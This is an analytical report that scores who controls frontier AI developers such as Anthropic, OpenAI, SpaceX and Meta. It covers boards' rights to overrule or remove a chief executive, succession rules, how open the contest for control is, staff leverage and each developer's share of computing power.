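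Shareholders can sue more easily at Anthropic than at SpaceX, at least over the company's public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation bring a derivative suit over the directors' duty to balance profit with other interests if they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, the threshold is about 24,000 shares. A court could enforce the duty, but it would not choose a new chief executive.

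#### What the Trust scores

Critics and the company disagree mainly about how the arrangement would work in a conflict. The Los Angeles Times column says the founders' control is designed to be impregnable and that it is unclear what would happen if the trustees lost faith in them. HeadTopics reports that Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley thinks the Trust can hold the company accountable only up to a point. Anthropic presented the Trust in 2023 as a modest experiment. Its 2026 filing still describes the Trust as independent, but qualifies the power to elect and remove directors with the word "generally".

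Anthropic scores 2 if someone independent of the Amodeis holds the seventh board seat. The chief executive then cannot outvote the directors who could dismiss him, and he cannot change their powers alone. The score would be 1 if the seat were empty when a dispute began and he could break the tie. It would also be 1 if three of the other founders always voted with him and he could rely on the employees to join them. No evidence establishes such a bloc, and nobody has publicly reported an attempt by the Trust or the board to overrule him.

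### Why an untested right scores 2

Years without a dispute are weak evidence of whether a right to overrule or remove the head would work if someone used it. The head may be behaving well because the right is strong, or the people who hold the right may be keeping quiet because they expect to lose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks a right is equally likely to be sound or hollow. If ten quiet years are just as likely in either case, the chance that the right is sound is still 50% after those years. If ten quiet years are 90% likely with a sound right and 80% likely with a hollow one, the chance that it is sound rises only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%.

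Suppose a sound right to dismiss the head holds 80% of the time when used, and a hollow one 10% of the time. If the right starts with a 50% chance of being sound, a dismissal that lasts raises that chance to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. A dismissal that fails lowers it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%. One real use is much stronger evidence than a decade without any, which is why the score separates 2 from 3 and why a failed dismissal returns a developer to 1.

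A developer with a careful head and a strong board may never need to dismiss anyone, so it can stay at 2 indefinitely while a more troubled company earns a 3. The score rates the evidence for a rule, and good behaviour by the current head is not evidence that the rule would restrain a worse head. A board can still produce some evidence without a crisis by delaying a release over the head's objection. If the delay holds, the note on overruling can show a 3, though the score stays at 2.

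Some rights work by deterrence, so a documented case of the head backing down should count as a use of the right. The evidence must show that the head wanted a particular course, that the holder of the right threatened to use it, and that the head then gave way. Court testimony, minutes or an account from both sides is enough, but not a company's statement that its board is respected. If the threat was dismissal, the score rises to 3 only after the retreat has lasted a year with the right still in place. If the threat was only to block a release, the retreat changes only the note.

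Suppose Anthropic's directors told Dario Amodei they would replace him unless he withdrew a model, and he withdrew it. If both sides later confirmed this under oath, the model stayed off the market for a year, and the directors kept their powers, Anthropic's score would rise from 2 to 3, even though nobody lost their job. If it became known only that the model was late, the score would stay at 2, because models are late for many reasons.

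## Scoring how leaders are replaced

When a board dismisses its chief executive, the replacement may still answer to the person who left, because the job and the control rights behind it pass to new holders separately. Control rights include special shares, seats in a founders' company and trustee positions.

Alphabet replaced its chief executive in December 2019 without transferring the founders' control rights. Larry Page stepped down as chief executive and Sergey Brin as president, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, succeeded Page. Both founders kept their board seats and their shares with ten votes each, so they still had the power to have Pichai replaced.

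Control can also pass to someone new while the chief executive stays. For example, if a controlling shareholder who has never worked at the company dies, their shares may go to an heir with no interest in AI.

The succession score in the control profile covers how a developer's head is replaced. A note beside the score gives a rating, on the same scale, for how control rights pass to a new holder. At a company with a majority holder, this note can matter more than the score, because whoever inherits the majority holder's votes can replace the new head.

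### Polity's scale for choosing leaders

Polity uses a three-point scale, called the regulation of chief executive recruitment, to rate how far rules determine the choice of a national leader.

| Polity rating | How leaders take office | Succession score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, unregulated | By force | 0 |
| 2, designational or transitional | An elite chooses from its own ranks without formal competition, or the country is moving between systems | 1 |
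| 3, regulated | By hereditary succession or competitive election | 2 if nobody has used the procedure, 3 if it has produced a successor |

A general who seizes power and then wins a staged election keeps a rating of 1. The rating rises only after a designated or elected successor replaces him. One-party states are usually rated 2, because the method of choosing the next leader depends on whichever group is in power.

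Hereditary monarchies get the same rating as democracies because the scale measures only whether an established rule settles who comes next. Under strict primogeniture the eldest son inherits whatever the king prefers, so the successor is known in advance. Polity has separate scales for how competitive the choice is and who may take part in it, and hereditary monarchies score low on both. The control profile likewise measures openness separately, in the contest score. A developer could therefore have a succession score of 3 even if its leadership is closed to every outsider.

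A founder who leaves his shares by will can choose any heir and change his choice at any time, so his control rights score 1 even if the company is hereditary. They would score 2 or 3 only if a document he could not rewrite fixed who received them.

### Three questions and the "missing" entry

The analyst reads the charter, the bylaws and any published succession policy, then answers these questions in order.

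1. Does any document or law say who chooses the next head? If not, the score is 0.
2. Can the head name the successor, outvote the people who choose, or rewrite the rule alone? Do most of the people who choose depend on the head for their own jobs? If the answer to either is yes, the score is 1.
3. Has the procedure produced a new head who stayed for at least a year? If not, the score is 2. If so, it is 3.

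American companies will rarely score 0. In Delaware, for example, the board can fill a vacant office if the bylaws don't provide another method. A government programme set up by decree could more easily have no rule for filling a vacancy.

If outsiders cannot read a developer's documents, the entry is "missing". A 0 means that no rule exists, which is a much stronger claim than that none has been published. Polity also uses codes outside its scale for years of foreign occupation, collapse or transition. Suppose two developers score 3 and 1 and a third publishes nothing. Entering a 0 for the third would give an average of 1.33, but if its true score were 3, the average would be 2.33. It is more accurate to report that the average lies between 1.33 and 2.33.

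#### Five ways a head can leave

The second question needs a separate answer for each way a head might leave, because a head may control the choice of successor in one case and have no say in another. The score is 1 if the head controls that choice in at least one kind of exit they can arrange while alive, because a head who expects a hostile board to remove them can retire first.

Meta and Microsoft show how much the answers can differ between two listed companies.

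| Event | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retirement | Mark Zuckerberg can choose the directors who choose his successor, and keeps his votes | The board chooses |
| Dismissal | The board can dismiss him, but he can then replace the board | The board chooses |
| Sudden death | The board fills the post, but whoever inherits his ten-vote shares may be able to replace the board | The board fills the post, and no special votes pass to anyone |
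| Merger | No deal can pass without his votes, so he can bargain over who runs the combined company | The board negotiates and dispersed shareholders vote |
| A founder's quarrel and exit | He can leave his job and take his votes with him | A founder who leaves has one vote per share, like everyone else |

Incapacity is harder to handle than death because somebody has to declare it. The United States Constitution gives that task to the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet, and companies mostly leave it to the board. At SpaceX, only Class B shareholders can remove Elon Musk. The other Class B shareholders could not outvote his shares even if he were in a coma. Unless the charter makes an exception for incapacity, removing him would require the consent of whoever had legal authority to vote on his behalf.

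A merger can make a developer's own succession rules irrelevant. When SpaceX absorbed xAI, the power to choose who ran xAI passed to SpaceX. Musk headed both companies, so this made little immediate difference. At a developer with independent directors, a merger could replace a procedure that scores 3 with one that scores 1.

### Microsoft's search in 2013 and 2014

Steve Ballmer announced in August 2013 that he would retire as Microsoft's chief executive within a year, once the board had found a successor. The board set up a four-person search committee under John Thompson, its lead independent director, and hired a recruitment firm. Thompson wrote that December that the committee had started with more than 100 names, spoken to several dozen people and then focused on about 20. On 4 February 2014 the board appointed Satya Nadella, who ran the company's cloud business. He still held the post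 ten years later.

This earns Microsoft a 3. Its past leaders had some part in the search, since Bill Gates, the co-founder and chairman, sat on the committee and Ballmer was still a director. But each owned only around 4% of the company, and neither could have imposed a candidate on the other directors. Gates stepped down as chairman the day Nadella was appointed, and Thompson replaced him.

Alphabet changed chief executives in 2019 without a public search. The outgoing chief executive and his closest colleague together held most of the votes, and they announced the decision jointly. That succession scores 1. Alphabet now scores 2, because Pichai has no such block of votes and could not impose his own successor. It does not score 3, because the 2019 handover did not test whether the board can choose a chief executive whom the outgoing one has not picked.

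Both scores describe the parent company's chief executive. Pichai can replace Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, but Alphabet has no known published procedure for doing so, so the entry for that post is missing.

### What exchanges and regulators require

The New York Stock Exchange requires each listed company to adopt governance guidelines and publish them on its website. The guidelines must address management succession. Under the exchange's commentary, this should include how the board selects a chief executive and what it will do in an emergency or when the chief executive retires. Controlled companies must also comply. But the rule sets no standard for the plan and does not require the company to publish a successor's name, so a paragraph saying the board reviews succession every year may be enough.

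Nasdaq has no equivalent rule, so it does not require the companies listed there, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and Anthropic, to have a succession policy. Microsoft's search shows that a Nasdaq company can still run an orderly succession.

Federal securities rules require listed companies to announce the resignation, retirement or dismissal of a chief executive, and the appointment of a new one, generally within four business days of the change. Companies must also disclose what senior executives would receive if they left. The rules do not require companies to disclose how they plan to replace a chief executive.

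Shareholders can ask for more. Until 2009, companies could usually keep succession proposals off the ballot by calling them ordinary business, but that year Securities and Exchange Commission staff reversed their position, saying that succession planning was a key board function. In February 2011, Apple's shareholders voted down a request for a written, published succession policy. Steve Jobs resigned six months later and recommended Tim Cook, whom the board appointed. Apple evidently had a plan, which shows why an unpublished plan should be scored as missing.

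OpenAI and DeepSeek are private, so none of these rules apply to them.

### What happens to special shares when a founder dies or leaves

Under Alphabet's charter, a Class B share normally becomes a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it or dies. Page and Brin can leave voting control of their Class B shares to each other, but those shares still convert nine months after the owner's death.

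Together the founders have about 52% of Alphabet's votes, split almost equally. If Page died and had left his votes to Brin, Brin alone would have a majority for up to nine months. Page's roughly 374 million Class B shares would then convert, and each would lose nine of its ten votes. The total would fall from 14.4 billion votes to about 11 billion, and Brin's share would be

3.74 / 11.03 = 34%.

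After Page's death, neither Brin nor Page's heirs could elect the board alone. Control would pass from the founder group to Brin and the other shareholders, and after Brin's death Alphabet would have no dominant shareholder. The rating for these control rights is 2 because neither founder can change the charter alone, although they could probably do so together.

Mark Zuckerberg's Class B shares in Meta can keep their special votes after he dies. Most transfers turn Class B shares into Class A, but the charter makes exceptions for family members and entities they own. Meta has told investors that on Zuckerberg's death his shares would go to the people or entities he has designated. His control rights therefore score 1. In 2016, Meta proposed issuing non-voting stock under terms that would have ended his special votes if he left the company's leadership, but it dropped the whole proposal in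 2017 after shareholders sued.

Meta returned to non-voting stock in October 2026. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the company announced a two-for-one split in which shareholders will receive non-voting Class C shares in January, and that a shareholder challenged the plan in a Delaware court within a week. After the split, Zuckerberg could sell or give away all his Class C shares, half of his stake, without losing any votes. His heirs could also sell Class C shares to pay a tax bill, which would remove one common way that family control weakens over a generation.

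#### Musk's Class B shares

SpaceX's Class B shares normally convert when they are sold. Whether they also convert on Musk's death depends on the exceptions in the charter. The entry should stay missing until someone has checked that wording, because the two possible answers have very different consequences.

If the shares can pass to his heirs without converting, the heirs will control both the general vote and the separate Class B vote that elects 51% of the directors. If the shares convert, his estate will have about 35% of the general votes, or less if his restricted shares lapse. The Class B right to elect a board majority would then pass to the other Class B holders, who have 0.477 billion shares, about 4% of the company.

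SpaceX scores 1 for the office of head in either case. While Musk is alive, he can choose the directors who would appoint his successor.

### Anthropic's founders and their successors

A founder's say over Anthropic's Class F share depends on keeping the job, whereas a founder at Meta or SpaceX could resign and keep his votes. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters account of a draft filing, founders can lose their place in the Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause".

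The limit on selling is loose, since Lichtenberg reports that co-founders can give away 98% of their shares and still keep their say. Each has about 240 million shares, so the 2% they must keep is 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offering price. If the founders give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged, they would still hold far more than that minimum.

Founders lose their vote when they resign, so a founder who thinks Dario Amodei is making a dangerous mistake may have to choose between staying to vote against him and leaving to say so publicly. Each resignation also gives the remaining founders more power. The table shows what happens as founders leave without being replaced, assuming Dario and Daniela Amodei both stay.

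| Founders left in the LLC | Votes needed | Effective number if all are independent | Effective number if the Amodeis always vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With five founders, for instance, the Amodei siblings count as one of four players. They are pivotal when they come second or third, so their index is 1/2. Each of the other three founders has an index of 1/6, so N = 1 / (1/4 + 3/36) = 3. With three founders left, the siblings alone would direct 50.1% of the general votes. The figures for six and four founders leave out ties, after which the decision normally passes to the public shareholders.

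#### Named successors

Founders who leave may be replaced. Dina reports that the filing lets the seven founders confidentially name ranked successors. In the Reuters account of the draft, the special share starts to expire only when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain, which suggests that successors can take the founders' places in the LLC. Lichtenberg's account of the public filing counts only the seven founders.

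If only founders count, the share starts to expire once five of them are gone, which will happen within their lifetimes or soon after. If successors count and can name their own successors, the group may be able to renew itself indefinitely, like a self-appointing board. Legal 500 notes that the share has no time limit. Many large investors want a time limit, and the Council of Institutional Investors recommends a maximum of seven years.

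Named successors would also make it easier for a founder to resign in protest. A founder whose chosen ally took over the vote would lose a job but leave the balance of votes in the LLC much the same. It is therefore worth checking the LLC agreement to see whether the list applies after a resignation or only after a death. The founders' control rights score 1 either way, because the founders choose their own successors.

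#### The trustees and the next chief executive

The Long-Term Benefit Trust would gain power if the founders left. thezvi expects it to run the company once enough of them have gone, and points out that the employees' Class E shares expire together with the founders' share. Founders and employees could then no longer combine to overrule the trustees, as they can now.

Trustees elect their own successors, so their seats also score 1, although Whitehead adds that they must consult the chief executive on appointments. He has no vote, but his advice could still matter because the five trustees serve one-year terms and he will have been there longer than nearly all of them.

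A body that chooses its own members can also fail to fill vacancies. After Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano left the Trust, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the Trust had replaced neither and had also left a board seat empty. Analysts should record how long each vacancy lasts, because the remaining members have extra power until it is filled.

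Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Trust's special share passes to another owner. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if the new owner were not bound by the company's mission. This protects the company's purpose better than it protects the choice of directors, since the new owner could still elect directors who interpret those provisions differently.

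The board chooses the next chief executive, and the Trust has a say only through the directors it elects. Anthropic scores 2 for the office, provided, as before, that someone independent of the Amodeis holds the seventh board seat. Anthropic is not known to have published an emergency plan or named a successor to Dario Amodei, so both entries are missing.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

The OpenAI Foundation holds OpenAI's control rights, so they would not change if Sam Altman or anyone else died or left their job. These rights score 1 because the Foundation's board fills its own vacancies. The Foundation appoints the Group's board, which would choose Altman's successor as CEO. Altman has one vote on each board, and the office of CEO scores 2.

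The failed attempt to replace Altman in 2023 does not lower this score, because it already counts against OpenAI under institutionalisation. It doesn't raise the score either, because neither interim CEO lasted a week.

OpenAI has not publicly named a successor to Altman, but in a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said it would be a failure on his part if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI as chief executive. The remark does not bind the board. If the board ever did appoint an AI, an analyst would have to ask who could alter the system or switch it off, because that person would fit the definition of a head better than the software would.

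At DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng can choose his successor as long as he holds a majority of the votes, so the score is 1. Under Chinese company law, a shareholder's heirs can inherit the shareholding unless the articles of association provide otherwise, so control would pass by inheritance if DeepSeek's articles have no such provision. However, Liang reportedly holds his shares through intermediate entities, whose own agreements could set different rules. The rating for control rights is missing.

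### Evidence that succession rules matter

Political scientists have studied succession mainly in autocracies, where a ruler's departure can start a war. The economist Gordon Tullock described a dilemma for rulers. Officials who don't know who will succeed the ruler have reason to fear the future and plot early, but a known heir has reason to end the ruler's reign sooner and attracts ambitious supporters while the ruler is still alive.

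Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested one solution, primogeniture (inheritance by the eldest son), with data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Under primogeniture, the heir is usually much younger than the king and can wait to inherit. Monarchs in states that practised it were less likely to lose their thrones to a revolt or a rival than those in states where nobles elected the king or a brother inherited. By 1801, every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies. The rule may not have caused the stability, since a king who was already secure would have found it easier to impose.

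*Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein, 2017) examines dictatorships since the Second World War and finds fewer coup attempts where established rules govern succession. Frantz and Stein argue that such rules persuade some members of the elite to wait their turn, which leaves plotters with fewer allies. They also used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of the rules from that of the dictator's security, because dictators who feel safe may be more willing to adopt succession rules.

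In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) studied succession rules in sub-Saharan African constitutions between 1960 and 2010. Autocracies whose constitutions specified a successor, such as the vice-president, were more likely to change leaders peacefully. With such a rule, everyone knows who takes over when the ruler dies, even if several people want the job.

Companies differ from these states in ways that weaken the comparison. Unhappy executives can leave and start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did, while a disappointed general has fewer options. Chief executives also retire routinely and rarely have to fear prison afterwards. The argument about coordination is the most likely to apply to companies. Staff, investors and suppliers have less reason to panic or pick sides when they know who will take over, and OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no permanent successor to offer them.

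Evidence from companies concerns the quality of successors more than the stability of the handover. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2007) studied 5,334 changes of chief executive at Danish companies. Because families may keep the job when business is good, which would bias a direct comparison of family and outside successors, the study used the sex of the departing chief's first child, which is close to random. A family member took over in about 39% of cases when the first child was a boy and 29% when it was a girl. Using this difference, the study estimated that choosing a family successor lowered operating profit as a share of company assets by at least four percentage points.

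The damage was greater at larger companies and in industries that were growing fast or employed highly skilled workers. Frontier AI developers fit all three descriptions. However, most of the Danish companies were far smaller, and profit is a poor guide to whether a successor would make careful decisions about a dangerous model. The study also concerns heirs who take over running the company. Zuckerberg's heirs could instead inherit his votes and hire a professional to run Meta, which might avoid some of the loss.

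The autocracy studies measure how long rulers last and whether power passes peacefully. A succession rule that protects a dictator from coups does so even if the dictator rules badly, so a high succession score is a good sign only if the institutionalisation score shows that someone can still remove the developer's head.

They also give a reason to look closely at Anthropic's confidential list. Keeping the names secret prevents rival camps from forming around an heir, the danger Tullock described. But staff, investors and regulators cannot prepare for a successor they don't know about. If two founders died in the same accident, the people directing half of Anthropic's general votes could include two whom only a small circle had ever considered for that role.

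## Scoring how open the contest for control is

The contest score rates who can compete for control of a company. A clear rule of succession can still exclude all but a few people. If a founder's majority of the votes must pass to his eldest child, everybody knows who will control the company next, and nobody else can compete for it.

### From Polity's scales to the contest score

The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual* has two scales for scoring how open the contest for control of a country is. Competitiveness describes how the country chooses its leader. Inheritance, appointment by a ruling circle and unopposed elections all get a 1, mixed and transitional systems get a 2, and elections between at least two major parties or candidates get a 3. Openness describes who could become leader. Hereditary rule gets a 1, and systems in which a monarch shares power with a chief minister get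 a 2 or 3. A country gets a 4 if everyone who is politically active could, in principle, become leader through a regular process.

The table adds Polity's rating for regulation, which the succession score uses. The last column is the control profile's own conversion.

| How the leader takes office | Regulation (1–3) | Competitiveness (0–3) | Openness (0–4) | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By force | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
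| By inheritance | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| By inheritance, with a chief minister whom the court appoints | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| By choice within an elite | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| By inheritance, with an elected chief minister | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| By restricted election | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| By competitive election | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Polity gives hereditary monarchies its top rating for regulation and its bottom rating for openness. The Soviet Union after Khrushchev came to power was nearly the reverse. Polity rates its recruitment as open, like modern Britain's, because a leader didn't need royal parents. But the party elite, not voters, chose the leader. In Polity's democracy index, openness earns a point only where competitiveness is at least 2, so the Soviet Union got no credit for openness. The contest score follows the same reasoning. For example, any engineer at SpaceX could in principle become its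 chief executive, but Elon Musk would choose who does.

For a company, the analyst answers three questions about the power to fill seats on the board.

1. Can one person decide who fills most of the seats? If so, the score is 0.
2. If the people in control stay united, can anyone else fill a seat against their wishes? If not, the score is 1.
3. Can those others fill most of the seats? If not, the score is 2. If so, it is 3.

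SpaceX and Meta score 0, as does DeepSeek if Liang Wenfeng still has a majority. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic each score 1. Alphabet's two founders can fill every board seat when they agree. At OpenAI, investors can remove some directors, but the Foundation picks the replacements. At Anthropic, the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fill all the seats between them. Microsoft scores 3 because its shares have one vote each and nobody has a large block. Unlike the top level of the other two scores, a 3 here doesn't require a challenger to have won at the company itself, because shareholders elsewhere have used the same procedure successfully.

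Anthropic's score could rise without any change to its charter. Libnanews reports that if the founders' special share ends while the Trust's remains, ordinary shareholders will decide the seats that the Trust does not fill. That would raise the score from 1 to 2, but the score should stay at 1 until it happens. Polity's coders also wait for promised changes to take effect. When a ruler who seized power tries to found a dynasty, they treat the country as in transition until the first successor takes office (Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers 2017, *Openness of Executive Recruitment*).

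### Five ways to challenge a controller

A shareholder who dislikes a board can nominate rival directors and campaign for them. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three of the company's twelve board seats after large index funds backed some of its candidates. The same campaign at SpaceX would fail even if every other shareholder supported it, because Musk has 82% of the votes. Shareholders also can't contest seats that another body has the right to fill, as the OpenAI Foundation and the Trust do. A staggered board only delays a challenger, because some of its seats come up for election each year.

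A takeover bidder tries to buy the votes instead of persuading the people who have them. Shares with ten votes each block this if their owner refuses to sell, and usually even if the owner agrees, because most of them turn into one-vote shares when sold. A buyer of Musk's whole stake would therefore get about 35% of SpaceX's votes. At Anthropic, a bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general votes, and the Trust would still choose most of the directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the company warns investors in its prospectus that this structure could hinder an unwanted merger or tender offer (a public offer to buy shareholders' stock).

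Control that several founders share is vulnerable to a quarrel. If Larry Page and Sergey Brin fell out, each would have about 26% of Alphabet's votes, and whoever won more than half of the remaining 48% would choose the board. Outside shareholders, normally excluded from the contest, would then decide it. A sole controller like Musk does not face this risk, and a binding agreement to vote together would protect a group from it. Anthropic's seven founders can split four to three without giving outsiders a say, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) notes that they have stayed united in the five years since they started the company. If a quarrel left fewer than three of them in the Founder LLC, the company would take back their special share, but only after 90 days and then another 450, about 18 months in all, according to Libnanews.

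Trustees can change who controls a company by voting among themselves. Three of Anthropic's five trustees could replace the directors whom the Trust elects, if each trustee has one vote. The Tech Portal reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors, although HeadTopics reports that the founders have a say over the fourth. At OpenAI, the equivalent is a vote of the Foundation's board. Los Angeles Times' *Why OpenAI’s restructuring could reshape the artificial intelligence landscape* cites two people familiar with the arrangement who said that the Foundation's directors cannot dismiss the company's executives directly. They would have to replace the company's directors and rely on the new ones to act. SpaceX and Meta have no such body. Ordinary shares give no vote in these bodies where they exist, and the special class of shares that gives the trustees their power also keeps public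 shareholders out.

No class of shares can stop staff from leaving together, or threatening to, because a walkout doesn't depend on votes, but pay can discourage it. The Tech Portal reports that most people who held Anthropic shares before the listing must wait up to 180 days to sell them, although staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of theirs immediately. An employee who joined a mass walkout during that period would be hurting the price of shares she could not yet sell.

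### The 2025 bid for OpenAI

On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. *'OpenAI is not for sale'* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) describes the target as the non-profit that controlled the company, while *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025) describes it as the company's operating assets. OpenAI's reply, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*, refers to an offer for all the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the non-profit. The non-profit's assets included its control of the business.

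Two days later Musk offered to drop the bid if OpenAI remained a non-profit, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI board rejects Musk's $97.4 billion offer*. On the Friday, OpenAI's board unanimously refused the bid. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company*, the board wrote in its letter that the bid would not serve OpenAI's mission, and questioned whether it was genuine given the number of conditions attached. Reuters' *OpenAI board rejects Musk's $97.4 billion offer* (2025) adds that the board dismissed any future bid as disingenuous.

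The OpenAI board's refusal was final because a charity has no shareholders, so only the board could accept a bid, whatever the price. When Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, by contrast, he could have bypassed the directors by making a tender offer directly to shareholders.

The episode is weaker evidence of whether the board would have sold to someone else. Musk ran a competitor and was suing OpenAI, so the directors had reasons to turn him down that had nothing to do with the principle. They were also considering a plan, announced in December 2024, under which the non-profit would have exchanged its control for shares in a new company. Musk's offer gave regulators a figure to compare with whatever the non-profit would receive. OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, and in October the non-profit kept the right to appoint directors and received a 26% stake. The Los Angeles Times values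 the stake at about $130 billion, a third more than Musk had offered for everything, although OpenAI's valuation had risen a great deal in between.

Buying OpenAI's shares would not give a bidder control today either, because the Foundation would still appoint the directors. Control can change hands if the Foundation agrees to sell, but nobody can compete for it without the Foundation's consent. The contest score is still 1, as it was before the bid.

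### Why staff have leverage and how they could lose it

In 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed a decision on which its investors had no vote. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, explains such power by supply and demand. An AI technologist had once told the essayist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had grown by 2025, but training a replacement still took years, and leading researchers could earn $5 million or more a year.

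Prices soon went much higher. In June 2025 Sam Altman, whose company was trying to keep its staff, said that Meta had offered some of them signing bonuses of $100 million. The following month Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a maker of coding software, and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers, without buying the company. The deal removed much of the value of controlling Windsurf.

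Brookings also describes the limits of this leverage. Probably no employee can stop a release alone, the head controls the budget, and people who resign in protest get replaced, often by others who share their views. Leverage can also work in the head's favour, as it did for Altman. It belongs in a note to the contest score because it gives nobody a right to choose a director.

The essay proposes that staff could ask for the right to elect a board member. If the controllers could not veto the staff's choice, a developer that scored 1 would move up to 2. Anthropic has given its employees something much weaker. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the employees' special stock, which was then still being planned, as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. No published account indicates that employees can use that stock to elect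 directors.

Staff would lose leverage if AI systems could do their research. Suppose AI systems do a fraction *a* of a developer's research, and the people who walk out did a fraction *f* of the rest. The developer then loses *f* × (1 − *a*) of its research. If *f* is 0.9, the loss is 90% when *a* is 0 and 18% when *a* is 0.8. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the AI systems can carry on without the people who left.

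If every AI-run project still needs a person to choose the question or check the result, a walkout by these people could stop all the projects, even when a is 0.8. Automation might then give a few people more leverage before it takes leverage away from everyone. But a developer's head can win over ten people more easily than a thousand, by paying them more or choosing them for their loyalty. Similarly, in the argument about AI-enabled coups, refusal by soldiers and officials matters only while a leader needs them.

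Computing power also ties researchers to a few employers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing capacity in 2025. A researcher who resigns loses access to that capacity and can find similar resources at only a few other developers. The number of serious rivals therefore affects how credible a researcher's threat to leave is.

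### Counting the rivals

The formula for the effective number of controllers also works for developers, with shares of the industry in place of shares of voting power. Four developers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% have squared shares of 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. These sum to 0.30, which gives 1/0.30 = 3.3 effective rivals. If the second and third developers come under one controller, the shares become 40%, 50% and 10%, the sum rises to 0.42, and the effective number falls to 2.4. Combining two developers always adds twice the product of their shares to the sum, here 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12.

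Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025. It converts every type of chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
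| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

The squared shares add up to 0.222, so there were about 4.5 effective rivals among the five. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others at their medians, the effective number would be 4.1. The table leaves out DeepSeek and every other developer, so 4.5 describes only these five.

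Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains why the ranges are so wide. Google and Meta also use AI chips for advertising and other business, and outsiders have to guess how much goes to the frontier developers inside them. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including or excluding that computing power could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%.

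The answer changes more with the choice of measure. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, so counting only developers that own their chips, or whose parent company does, leaves Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The effective number then drops from 4.5 to 2.6. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone, the effective number is 1.9 based on chips at the end of 2025 and 1.7 based on their reported cloud spending that year ($16.3 billion and $6.8 billion).

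Revenue figures go out of date especially fast. Epoch AI's documentation cites a report that Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in all of 2025. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A revenue share calculated from 2025 figures would badly understate the company's position a year later. Computing power is the better measure of who could train the next model, while revenue is the better measure of who can pay for the one after that. Analysts should therefore give the date and the measure with every figure.

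### Holdings that link rivals

Several of the largest technology companies have money in more than one developer, and they often supply the same developers with computing power.

| Company | Its own AI developer | Stakes and commitments elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's own AI group | 14.7% of Anthropic; a $50 billion commitment to OpenAI |
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | 13.7% of Anthropic |
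| Microsoft | Microsoft AI | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; shares in Anthropic |
| Nvidia | Nvidia's own model teams | A $30 billion commitment to OpenAI; shares in Anthropic |

The Anthropic percentages come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds notes that can convert into shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%, but an ownership cap that Amazon chose not to waive prevents this. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced investments in Anthropic of up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion, respectively. Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet all bought more shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

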